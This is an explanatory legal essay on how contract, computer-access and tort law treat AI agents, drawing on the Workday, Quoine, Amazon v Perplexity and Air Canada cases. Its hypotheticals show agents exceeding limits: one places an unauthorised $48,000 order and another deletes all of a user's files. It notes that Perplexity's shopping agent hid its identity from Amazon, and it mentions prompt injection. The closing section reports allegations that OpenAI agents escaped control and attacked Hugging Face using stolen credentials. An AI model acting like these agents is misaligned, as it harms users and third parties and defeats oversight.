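No court has yet found that Workday was an employer's agent. The 2024 order decided only that Mobley's allegations were plausible. In May 2025, Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for older applicants to pursue their age claims together. In June 2026, the court rejected Workday's argument that its liability as an agent under California law depends on its customers' liability, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

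Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked the court to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday also opposed the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that the hearing on breaking up the group is set for 9 March 2027.

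Even a final victory for Mobley wouldn't make every software vendor a legal agent. The case concerns employment statutes that mention agents, and the people suing aren't Workday's customers. But Chang argues that "agent" has its ordinary common-law meaning in those statutes. If Chang is right, similar reasoning could apply to vendors in other fields.

Suppose Alice's company rents its purchasing agent from a vendor whose service chooses suppliers and places orders. That vendor looks more like Workday than like a spreadsheet maker. If the vendor were the company's legal agent, it would owe the company a duty of loyalty and couldn't secretly take commissions from suppliers. If the company had instead built the agent itself and run it on a freely available model, it would probably have only a tool and no outside legal agent.

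In the first case, the vendor's contract could narrow its duties or cap what it must pay, though a clause stating that the vendor is not an agent wouldn't settle the question. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that users of large platforms routinely accept such terms without real power to negotiate. Some professions have duties that a contract can't remove. California, for example, bans licensed talent agencies from splitting fees with employers, but few such laws cover the fields where AI agents work.

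## Whose act is it when an agent makes a contract or enters a website?

To hold Alice's company to the $48,000 order, the unapproved firm doesn't need to show that the purchasing agent is a legal agent. Laws on electronic commerce generally treat what software does as the act of whoever uses it. In August 2026, a federal appeals court reasoned similarly about entering a website. It concluded that the shoppers who used an AI agent had entered Amazon's computers, and that the company behind the agent had not.

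### Electronic agents in American law

The main American statute on automated contracts is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), issued in 1999 by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. It applies only in states that have enacted it, and Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state has done so except New York, which has its own statute.

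UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to one, without a person reviewing it. This differs from the meaning of "agent" in agency law. UETA's official comments describe such a program as a tool and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. According to the comments, that includes acts the person carries out through an electronic agent. The firm can prove attribution with any kind of evidence, so a log that identifies Alice's purchasing agent would help.

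Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract, and so can an electronic agent and a person, even if no human on the automated side knew the terms. The drafters explain that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Alice's company therefore can't avoid the order just because nobody there wanted it. But the firm still has to show that a contract exists under ordinary contract law, for example by showing that it accepted the order.

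Section 10 deals with errors, and it helps the company less than one might expect. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, which is that state's version, contains two main protections:

- If the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too.
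- A person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can avoid its effect if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must also notify the other side promptly.

The second protection is meant for a shopper who types 110 instead of 11 on a website with no confirmation page. In Alice's case, her company's software made the error, and the statute leaves that situation to other law, including the law of mistake. The first protection would help only if the company and the firm had agreed on a check, such as a phone call to confirm any order over $10,000. They are unlikely to have done so if they had never traded before.

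UETA's drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming. They foresaw that artificial intelligence might change this, and left courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, UETA already applies to AI shopping agents, including when they make errors. It reports that providers manage the risk with contract terms, features that prevent errors and logs of what the agent did.

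### Unexpected actions under the UNCITRAL model law

The more recent Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) was written with AI in mind. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted it in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to governments that December. It has legal force only in countries that enact it.

The model law covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review or intervene. This includes "non-deterministic" systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input, as language models often do. UNCITRAL avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" in the rules because those words might imply that software has a will of its own. Its guide describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality".

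Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. The guide suggests looking for the person with the strongest link to the action and lists factors that may help, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected result doesn't by itself prevent attribution.

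This rule suits rented agents better than earlier UNCITRAL texts, which assumed that one of the parties programmed or operated the software. If a vendor runs Alice's purchasing agent on its own servers, her company is still probably the user, because the company deployed the agent to buy parts for itself. Article 7 doesn't affect any claim the company has against the vendor. It also leaves agency law in place, so a person who uses the software may be acting for someone else.

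Attribution doesn't settle what follows from the act. Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, would stop the other party from relying on an unexpected action if two conditions are met:

1. The party that used the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

According to the guide, article 8 covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and surprising outputs from a system that works as designed. Prompt injection seems to be a form of outside interference.

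Alice's company might struggle to meet the first condition. It never wanted a $48,000 order, but the test is what it could reasonably have expected, and information about how the system works may be relevant. Research such as Zhang and colleagues' shows that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. As these findings become well known, a company that gives an agent unrestricted access to an ordering system will find it harder to call an excessive order unforeseeable.

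UNCITRAL made article 8 optional because some participants thought existing law was sufficient and feared that a separate rule would interfere with it. Parties to a contract can also agree on a different rule. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are working with UNCITRAL to draft standard terms for businesses, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

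### Whose knowledge counts?

The law of mistake often depends on what the other side knew, which is hard to establish when no person on either side saw the deal. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a platform for trading cryptocurrencies and was by far the largest trader placing standing offers on it. In April 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to make related changes to its own trading program. The program lost access to outside prices, and the number of offers on the platform began to fall. The platform's software then wrongly calculated that two customers could no longer repay their loans, and automatically bought the cryptocurrency Ether for them at the best price available.

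That price came from B2C2, another trader. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed its software to use a price of 10 bitcoin per Ether when it had too few real offers to work from. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for Ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The majority of the court ruled that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling them. One of its two main reasons for rejecting the argument from mistake was that the customers were mistaken about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contracts. Both sides' programs had arrived at the price exactly as their rules required.

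Secondly, B2C2 hadn't known of any mistake. Because its program always gave the same output for the same input, the majority considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time of programming until the contract was formed. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" the morning after the trades, but the contracts already existed.

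Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances, which was obviously that something had gone badly wrong. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and using them shouldn't bind people to a deal that anyone would recognise as the result of a malfunction.

The majority's approach offers certainty to traders, who may have resold their purchases within seconds, but it is hard to apply to a language model. Nobody programmed Alice's agent to order $48,000 of parts, so the programmer's state of mind reveals little about the order. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* calls this the "Knowledge Issue" and asks whose mental state should count when such a system makes a contract without human involvement. Lord Mance's test avoids the problem because it doesn't require anyone to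 have predicted the deal.

### Does the $48,000 order bind Alice's company?

In most American states, the order probably binds the company if the firm accepted it and had no reason to suspect a mistake. The law attributes the order to the company, and the lack of human review doesn't prevent a contract. Alice's instruction was private, so it doesn't limit what the software's order means to an outsider.

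The company's best argument would be mistake. American courts can release a party from a contract it made by serious mistake if the other side knew or had reason to know of the mistake, though usually not if the party took the risk of that mistake. The company would have a strong case if the firm had put hidden instructions in the supplier's email, but a weak one if the email was an honest advertisement and the parts were fairly priced. Even Lord Mance's test might not help in the second case, because a $48,000 order at normal prices doesn't look like a malfunction.

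In Singapore, the majority's first reason in *Quoine* would be another obstacle. The company expected its agent to stay within the limit, much as the customers believed the platform would work properly. The agent made no mistake about the price or the goods.

The answer could differ if Ben, the human buyer from the earlier examples, had placed the order, because the firm would then have to show that he had actual or apparent authority.

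| What the firm knew | The AI agent placed the order | Ben placed the order |
|---|---|---|
| The company had paid for similar orders before | Probably binding | Probably binding, through apparent authority |
| Nothing about the company except the order itself | Probably binding | Probably not binding, unless the company later approved it |
| The buyer's limit was $5,000 | The company has a good argument from mistake | Not binding, because the firm couldn't reasonably believe Ben had authority |

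The second row matters most. If Ben had apparent authority, the company would be in much the same position as with the software. Without that authority, agency law would protect the company from a stranger, but the rules on electronic agents probably would not. Classing the software as a tool can therefore leave its user worse off than employing a disobedient person. Classing it this way also answers Chesterman's objection, because the firm can still claim against the company.

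A court could reduce the difference by asking about authority, as agency law does. Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law comes close to this, but under it the company has to disown an order that already counts as its own act. With Ben, the firm first has to show that the order was the company's act.

### How Comet shopped on Amazon

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity was about computer access, but it also depended on whose act the software had carried out. The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) describes the technology in detail. Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer, like Google Chrome, and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asked it to find something on Amazon, it worked like this:

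1. The Assistant took screenshots of what the browser was showing.
2. It sent them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers replied with instructions for navigating the site.
4. The Assistant carried them out in the browser, which exchanged data with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court took its clearest account of this arrangement from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), which EFF, a digital rights group, and its allies filed in support of Perplexity.

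Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products weren't welcome in its store, and repeated this afterwards. Much of the dispute concerned the user-agent string, a short label that a browser sends to a website to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed when the Assistant was active and so let Amazon block it. In the terms of the technical standards, this was closer to impersonation than to delegation, because the Assistant worked inside the customer's account without identifying itself.

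### The March 2026 injunction

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win its CFAA claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and obtained information, causing at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), on 9 March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Judge Maxine Chesney had earlier indicated that the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Amazon's employees had also spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, which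 brought Amazon's losses to well over $5,000.

This distinction between the user's permission and the platform's came from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. As part of a promotion, it caused messages to go to users' friends within Facebook, and it continued after Facebook demanded that it stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under this ruling, a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if users willingly shared their login details. No court had previously applied this rule to AI agents.

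If Perplexity was in Power's position, its users' consent wasn't enough, because Amazon had clearly refused access. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction while it considered the case.

### "A tool, not a person"

On 4 August 2026, three judges unanimously cancelled the injunction. They asked who had accessed Amazon's computers, a question the court had passed over in *Power Ventures* by assuming that the access was Power's. They didn't decide whether Amazon's refusal counted.

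The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges read that word to mean a person or an organisation. On that reading, the Assistant couldn't be responsible, because "[h]owever advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person".

That didn't settle the case, since a tool can have more than one possible user. Amazon argued that Perplexity was using the Assistant, because Perplexity's servers directed it and it chose its own steps "like an efficient human shopper". Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout without Apple entering the store's website.

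The court sided with Perplexity. The Supreme Court has described access as the act of entering a computer system, and only the user's browser had done that. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, which did not by themselves amount to entry.

The judges found further support in the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. They reached the same result under the Californian law, which defines access more broadly but also focuses on the person who causes it.

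Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which the court considered a rather abstract injury. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

The court limited its decision in several ways:

- It ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and sent the case back to the district court.
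- It considered access under the two statutes, not whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a tort.
- It left open whether Perplexity might, on different facts, control the Assistant closely enough to enter Amazon's servers itself.
- It said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September and left the August ruling in place.

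The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent covers two statutes and one product, at an early stage of the case. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the result but notes that it did not overturn *Power Ventures*.

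### Who benefits from the tool classification?

Perplexity benefited because its agent was classed as the user's tool. If the court had seen Perplexity as a delegate that entered Amazon on the user's behalf, the company would have looked much more like Power, and would have needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's. In the Workday case, by contrast, the court treated a company that performs a service through software as a possible legal agent. The two approaches don't formally conflict, because they concern different statutes, but a vendor may want to avoid being classed as anyone's agent in either kind of case.

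The protection depends on where the traffic comes from. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) advises developers that a product is less likely to raise problems under the CFAA if the user's own device contacts the other website. Suppose two vendors offer Alice's company purchasing agents with the same model and instructions. The first runs in a browser on her laptop, and the second runs on its vendor's servers and contacts suppliers' websites from there. Alice would notice little difference, but only the first closely resembles Comet.

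This makes some sense in a law about breaking into computers, where it matters whose machine was used to get in. But it is a poor guide to who controlled the agent, because the vendor's model would choose each click in both versions. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's article, expects courts to examine what providers do for their users. He thinks the provider would become the one acting at some "undefined and currently invisible line", and he warns of inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

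Users now face more legal risk because a court has identified them as the ones who enter the website. Amazon could close a customer's account or sue for breach of its terms. Goldman also asks whether Amazon could bring hacking claims against users. The judges thought Congress probably did not want to criminalise people for using Comet in this way. But they said so while rejecting the claim against Perplexity, and no user was a party to the case.

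Website owners can still sue for breach of contract, interference with property and unfair competition, according to Ropes & Gray. The firm cites the case of hiQ, a data company that won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn over collecting public profiles. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages against hiQ. If Alice's company has accepted a supplier's terms that ban AI agents, the company is the obvious target for a similar claim, no matter who built its agent.

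### Should users be allowed to bring their agents?

An article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's Digest argues for a presumption that an agent may enter a website if its user has authorised it. The argument is that customers already have the right to log in, compare prices and buy things, and an agent does those things for them. If the platform can veto the agent, it can decide which software its customers use. Amazon has a commercial reason to do so, because it launched its own AI agents in 2025. EFF similarly supports the Ninth Circuit's view that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

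Amazon replies that customers can't give an agent permission to use its servers, because they don't own them, and that Amazon has to deal with the security risks, the cost of detecting agents and complaints about bad purchases. If an agent hides its presence, the shop also can't treat it differently when something goes wrong. Goldman sympathizes with both sides because website owners need the power to keep out hostile traffic but will claim more of it than they need.

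The security argument for excluding agents is stronger in general than Amazon's evidence made it. Prompt injection and the Hugging Face incident are good reasons for caution. But they justify excluding agents that cause harm or conceal what they are, not every agent that competes with the shop's own.

A presumption could allow for this by protecting only agents that identify themselves, and by requiring the platform to give a security reason for blocking one. A token that names both the customer and the agent would meet the first condition. It would also make the agent easier to block, so the second condition would have to be enforceable. Hardt's AAuth leaves out the agent's name for this reason. The August ruling imposed neither condition, and it currently doesn't require Perplexity to reveal when the Assistant is shopping.

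## Who is liable when an agent causes harm?

An agent can also cause harm without making a contract or accessing anyone's website. The injured person then usually relies on tort law, which covers wrongs other than breach of contract, and has to find a person or company to sue.

Suppose Clara, a wedding photographer, keeps her business records and family photographs with an online storage company. The company uses an AI agent from a separate developer to delete duplicate files, and the agent has permission to delete files in every customer's account. It wrongly treats all of Clara's files as duplicates and deletes them, and nobody can recover them. Nobody had hacked the agent or told it to delete originals.

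Clara would start with her contract, since contracts are the main way that businesses divide up the risks of AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). But the storage company's terms may cap what it has to pay, and Clara has no contract with the developer. She would therefore look at four other routes:

| Route | What Clara must prove | Main difficulty |
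|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company or developer owed her a duty of care, was careless, and so caused a foreseeable loss | Finding a careless person or company |
| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a wrong closely connected with the job | The agent isn't an employee |
| Non-delegable duty | The defendant had to ensure her protection, whoever did the work, and that protection fell short | Few relationships create such a duty |
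| Product liability | A defective product caused a kind of damage that the law covers | Software may not be a product, and lost files may not count as damage |

### The UK legal statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement in July 2026 on how these routes apply to AI in England and Wales. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only unintended harm. It defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous" and concludes that existing law can handle most disputes without a special regime for AI.

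The UKJT's statement doesn't bind any court, but judges may still follow it because they have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* points out. For now, the statement is a prediction by well-placed lawyers in a field where few cases have reached the courts.

### Negligence

Software can't be careless in the legal sense, so a negligence claim has to concern what people and companies did before the deletion. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the UKJT would approach false statements by chatbots by looking for careless decisions in design, testing and deployment instead of examining the output itself. Clara could take the same approach and ask whether the storage company had tried the agent on copies first, limited how many files it could delete in one night, or kept deleted files for a month.

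American courts sometimes judge such precautions with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that keeping deleted files for a month costs the company $20,000 a year, and a mass deletion would cost customers $5 million. If the chance of a mass deletion is 1% a year, the expected annual loss is $50,000 and the company should have paid for the precaution. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $5,000 and the company wasn't negligent under this test.

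Nobody has a good estimate of P for AI agents, and Clara couldn't get one from Zhang and colleagues' tests, which don't measure everyday use.

She must also prove causation, usually by showing that the loss would not have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness. That is fairly easy against the storage company, because she could have recovered the files if it had kept them for a month. To succeed against the developer, she might have to show that better testing would have revealed the fault, which is hard when nobody can fully explain why the model chose those files. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) compares this problem to medical malpractice, where courts already deal with uncertainty about whether a treatment would have worked.

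English law relaxes the test in limited circumstances. If several parties each carelessly contributed to one harm, and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it, a claimant may need to show only that a party "materially contributed to the damage". Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UKJT sees no reason in principle why this couldn't apply to AI. It could help a claimant if several vendors' agents had gradually corrupted her records. Clara needs it less, because either proper testing or proper backups would have saved her files.

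The UKJT expects careless users of AI to be liable for foreseeable harm, and thinks developers of applications for a specific task will often owe a duty of care. Companies that train general-purpose models are less exposed to liability when someone else puts the model to an unforeseeable or poorly tested use. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls the application developers and deployers the "squeezed middle". In Clara's case, the developer sold an agent for deleting files, so it could hardly argue that deleting the wrong ones was unforeseeable. The company that trained the underlying model could argue this more plausibly.

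Greater autonomy also makes a developer's liability more likely, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. A developer or deployer could be liable for harm that an AI system causes on its own, unless the harm was unforeseeable. If a criminal misused the system, the developer or deployer would probably not be liable unless the system was obviously dangerous or they should have prevented the misuse. That last exception may be important for agents because prompt injection is a well-known attack, and a company that took no precautions against it would struggle to argue that only the attacker was liable.

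Clara could still lose some or all of her damages. A court could reduce them for contributory negligence if she had ignored advice to keep her own copies. English and American courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, and they don't always treat lost data as damaged property. This makes a claim against the developer especially difficult, because the developer never dealt with her.

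### Why nobody is vicariously liable for software

If Tom, a technician at the storage company, had carelessly deleted Clara's files, she could sue the company for his mistake even if it had trained and supervised him well. She would have to prove that Tom was negligent, but not that the company was.

The UKJT concludes that a party can't be vicariously liable for an AI agent. Vicarious liability requires another legal person who is also liable for the wrong, and an AI system has no legal personality. American law probably leads to the same result, since the Restatement treats programs as instruments of their users.

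An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. If Tom had switched off the agent's safety limit to finish the job sooner, Clara could base her claim on his mistake, as in an ordinary vicarious liability case.

### Duties that cannot be delegated

Some parties owe a duty that they can't pass to anyone else. They can hire a contractor or buy a machine to do the work, but they remain liable if the protection they owed falls short. The UKJT's consultation draft didn't discuss these duties, but the final version adds a section on them. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) lists an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, a hospital's duty when treating patients, and the duty that arises when work on a highway endangers road users.

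In the UKJT's example, a National Health Service trust buys a diagnostic tool and uses it on patients. If the tool harms a patient, the trust can't avoid liability by blaming the developer for the defect. The trust is likely to be liable even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the use of AI. It may be able to recover some of the compensation from a developer at fault, as the law firm Mills & Reeve notes, but the patient doesn't have to wait for that dispute to be resolved.

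In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court set out when these non-delegable duties arise. The case concerned a pupil injured during a swimming lesson that a contractor ran for her school, and one of the court's conditions was that the contractor had been negligent in doing the work. If a hospital's agent deletes a patient's allergy record even though the developer, the hospital and their staff all took reasonable care, that condition is not met. A court could instead ask whether the patient's care fell below the proper standard, whoever or whatever provided it. That would protect patients better and seems close to what the UKJT has in mind, but no English court has confirmed this approach for AI.

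Clara probably can't use this route anyway. The law has imposed such duties mainly where someone is vulnerable or in another's care, and a storage company's customer is usually neither.

### The gap between an agent and an employee

Comparing Tom with the agent shows how much Clara loses when software does the job:

| What else happened | Tom carelessly deleted the files | The agent deleted them |
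|---|---|---|
| The company carelessly kept no backups | Company liable | Company probably liable for its own carelessness |
| A manager carelessly switched off a safety limit | Company liable | Company liable for the manager's carelessness |
| The company and everyone else took reasonable care | Company liable for Tom's mistake | Company probably not liable in negligence |

The lack of vicarious liability therefore leaves a smaller gap than it might seem to. People chose the agent, gave it permissions and decided what backups to keep, and any of those decisions could support a claim if it was careless. But proving carelessness is harder than proving that Tom deleted the wrong folder, and the company holds most of the evidence.

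In the last row, the company has shed a liability by replacing a person with software, although the risk to its customers may not have fallen. This is the best argument for changing the law. But the UKJT doesn't recommend a special regime, and Herbosch argues for targeted refinements to tort law instead of an overhaul. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (2026), whose members represent injured claimants, welcomed the UKJT's draft but asked it to explore personal injury further.

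A legislature could extend vicarious liability to software. Courts would then need a substitute for the employee's negligence, and might ask whether the act would have been careless if a person had done it. That question is easy to answer when an agent does a technician's work, but harder when it compares ten million files in an hour, because no person does that job.

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) raises the question of whether to give AI systems legal personality in England and Wales. On the UKJT's reasoning, if an AI system could itself be liable, it might also be possible to hold a company vicariously liable for it. Without vicarious liability, legal personality could leave Clara worse off, with a valid claim against software that owns nothing. Compulsory insurance could pay such claims, but a legislature could equally require the deployer to carry insurance without giving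 the software legal personality.

To make fault easier to prove, the European Union proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The EU dropped the proposal but did adopt a broader law on defective products, which doesn't require a claimant to prove fault.

### Is an agent a product?

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for damage from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. An agent that makes a mistake isn't automatically defective, just as a car isn't defective merely because it was in a crash.

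American law commonly distinguishes manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design, from design defects, where the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. A manufacturer can be liable for a manufacturing defect even if it was careful, whereas the test for a design defect often resembles negligence. Herbosch would class inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help claimants, but all copies of a model usually share the same training, so a developer could reply that the fault lies in the design.

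Courts have also had to decide whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida treated an AI app as a product for strict liability purposes, according to Super Lawyers' *Liability and Risk Management*. The ruling came early in that case and doesn't settle the question for other courts.

In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers death, personal injury and damage to private property. SCL reports that the Act typically covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a household appliance, and excludes most standalone software. Clara's claim would therefore probably fail under the current Act, though the Law Commission is reviewing product liability.

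The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, removes much of the doubt about whether product liability covers software by defining software as a product. It covers AI systems whether they run on a customer's device or are provided over the internet, and treats their developers as manufacturers. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

If Clara lived in the EU, she could claim under the directive for her family photographs but not for her business records, because it covers the destruction or corruption of data unless the data is used for professional purposes. She also couldn't claim for photographs that she could restore from a free backup. Only individuals can claim, so Alice's company couldn't use the directive to recover money its agent had wasted.

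She would normally sue the agent's developer, not the storage company that deployed it. The storage company could count as a manufacturer too if it had put its own name on the agent or substantially modified it.

Several rules should help with the problems of proof. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the defendant doesn't comply. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. In judging whether a product is defective, the court considers how the product may keep learning after its release. A manufacturer can still raise a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, although countries may restrict that defence.

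The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. Developers often update agents, so courts may have to decide when a new version counts as a new product. Member states must put the new directive into national law by the same date. If a country is late, Clara generally couldn't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but national courts would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

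### The defence that the AI did it

A company may try to avoid all of these routes by arguing that the software is responsible for itself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes the early case on this, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about travelling to a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could book a full-price ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. But passengers had to apply before they flew, and the airline refused to pay.

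The airline in effect argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also said Moffatt could have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from "a static page or a chatbot".

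This was a small claim, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind courts. It also concerned a false statement on the company's own website, where the link between the company and the software is unusually clear. The UKJT would probably reach the same result, because it thinks a business generally represents that its website's chatbots speak with its authority. Clara's case involves an act rather than a statement, but the storage company would have no better reason to call its agent a separate entity.

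California has gone further and put the point in a statute, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still raise any other defence and present evidence on causation, foreseeability or whether someone else was partly at fault.

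The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the forbidden argument, so the statute mainly prevents future attempts. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version because they worried it could stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The final text expressly protects evidence on all three.

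If Clara sued in California, the statute would sort the storage company's arguments like this:

| The company's argument | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| The agent acted on its own, so the company isn't responsible | No |
| A hardware failure had destroyed the files before the agent ran | Yes, on causation |
| No reasonable company would have expected this kind of error | Yes, on foreseeability |
| The developer hid a known fault | Yes, on comparative fault |

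The first and third arguments can rest on the same evidence. A log showing that the agent ignored a clear instruction might support a claim that it acted alone or a claim that nobody could have foreseen what it did. Only the claim about foreseeability is allowed, so judges will have to make sure that defendants don't use it to argue that the agent acted alone. Defendants who claim they couldn't have foreseen the agent's behavior have to discuss what they knew and what they tested, which is considerably better for claimants.

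The statute doesn't remove the difference between an agent and an employee. According to the committee's analysis, plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. If the storage company took reasonable care, section 1714.46 gives Clara no new claim.

### What could OpenAI have foreseen?

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in a California court over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

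These are allegations "based on information and belief", and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI has acknowledged the attack, including its agents' use of stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's technical reports and stronger safeguards since July.

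Much will depend on how precisely a defendant has to foresee the harm. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not its exact course. That would weaken an argument by OpenAI that nobody expected hundreds of agents, each launched to work alone, to organise an attack through a service for installing software. An attack on an outside computer is an obvious risk of testing hacking skills with the usual safeguards removed. METR's account of the outage on 4 July gives the state some independent support, although an outage isn't the same as a warning that agents would attack another company.

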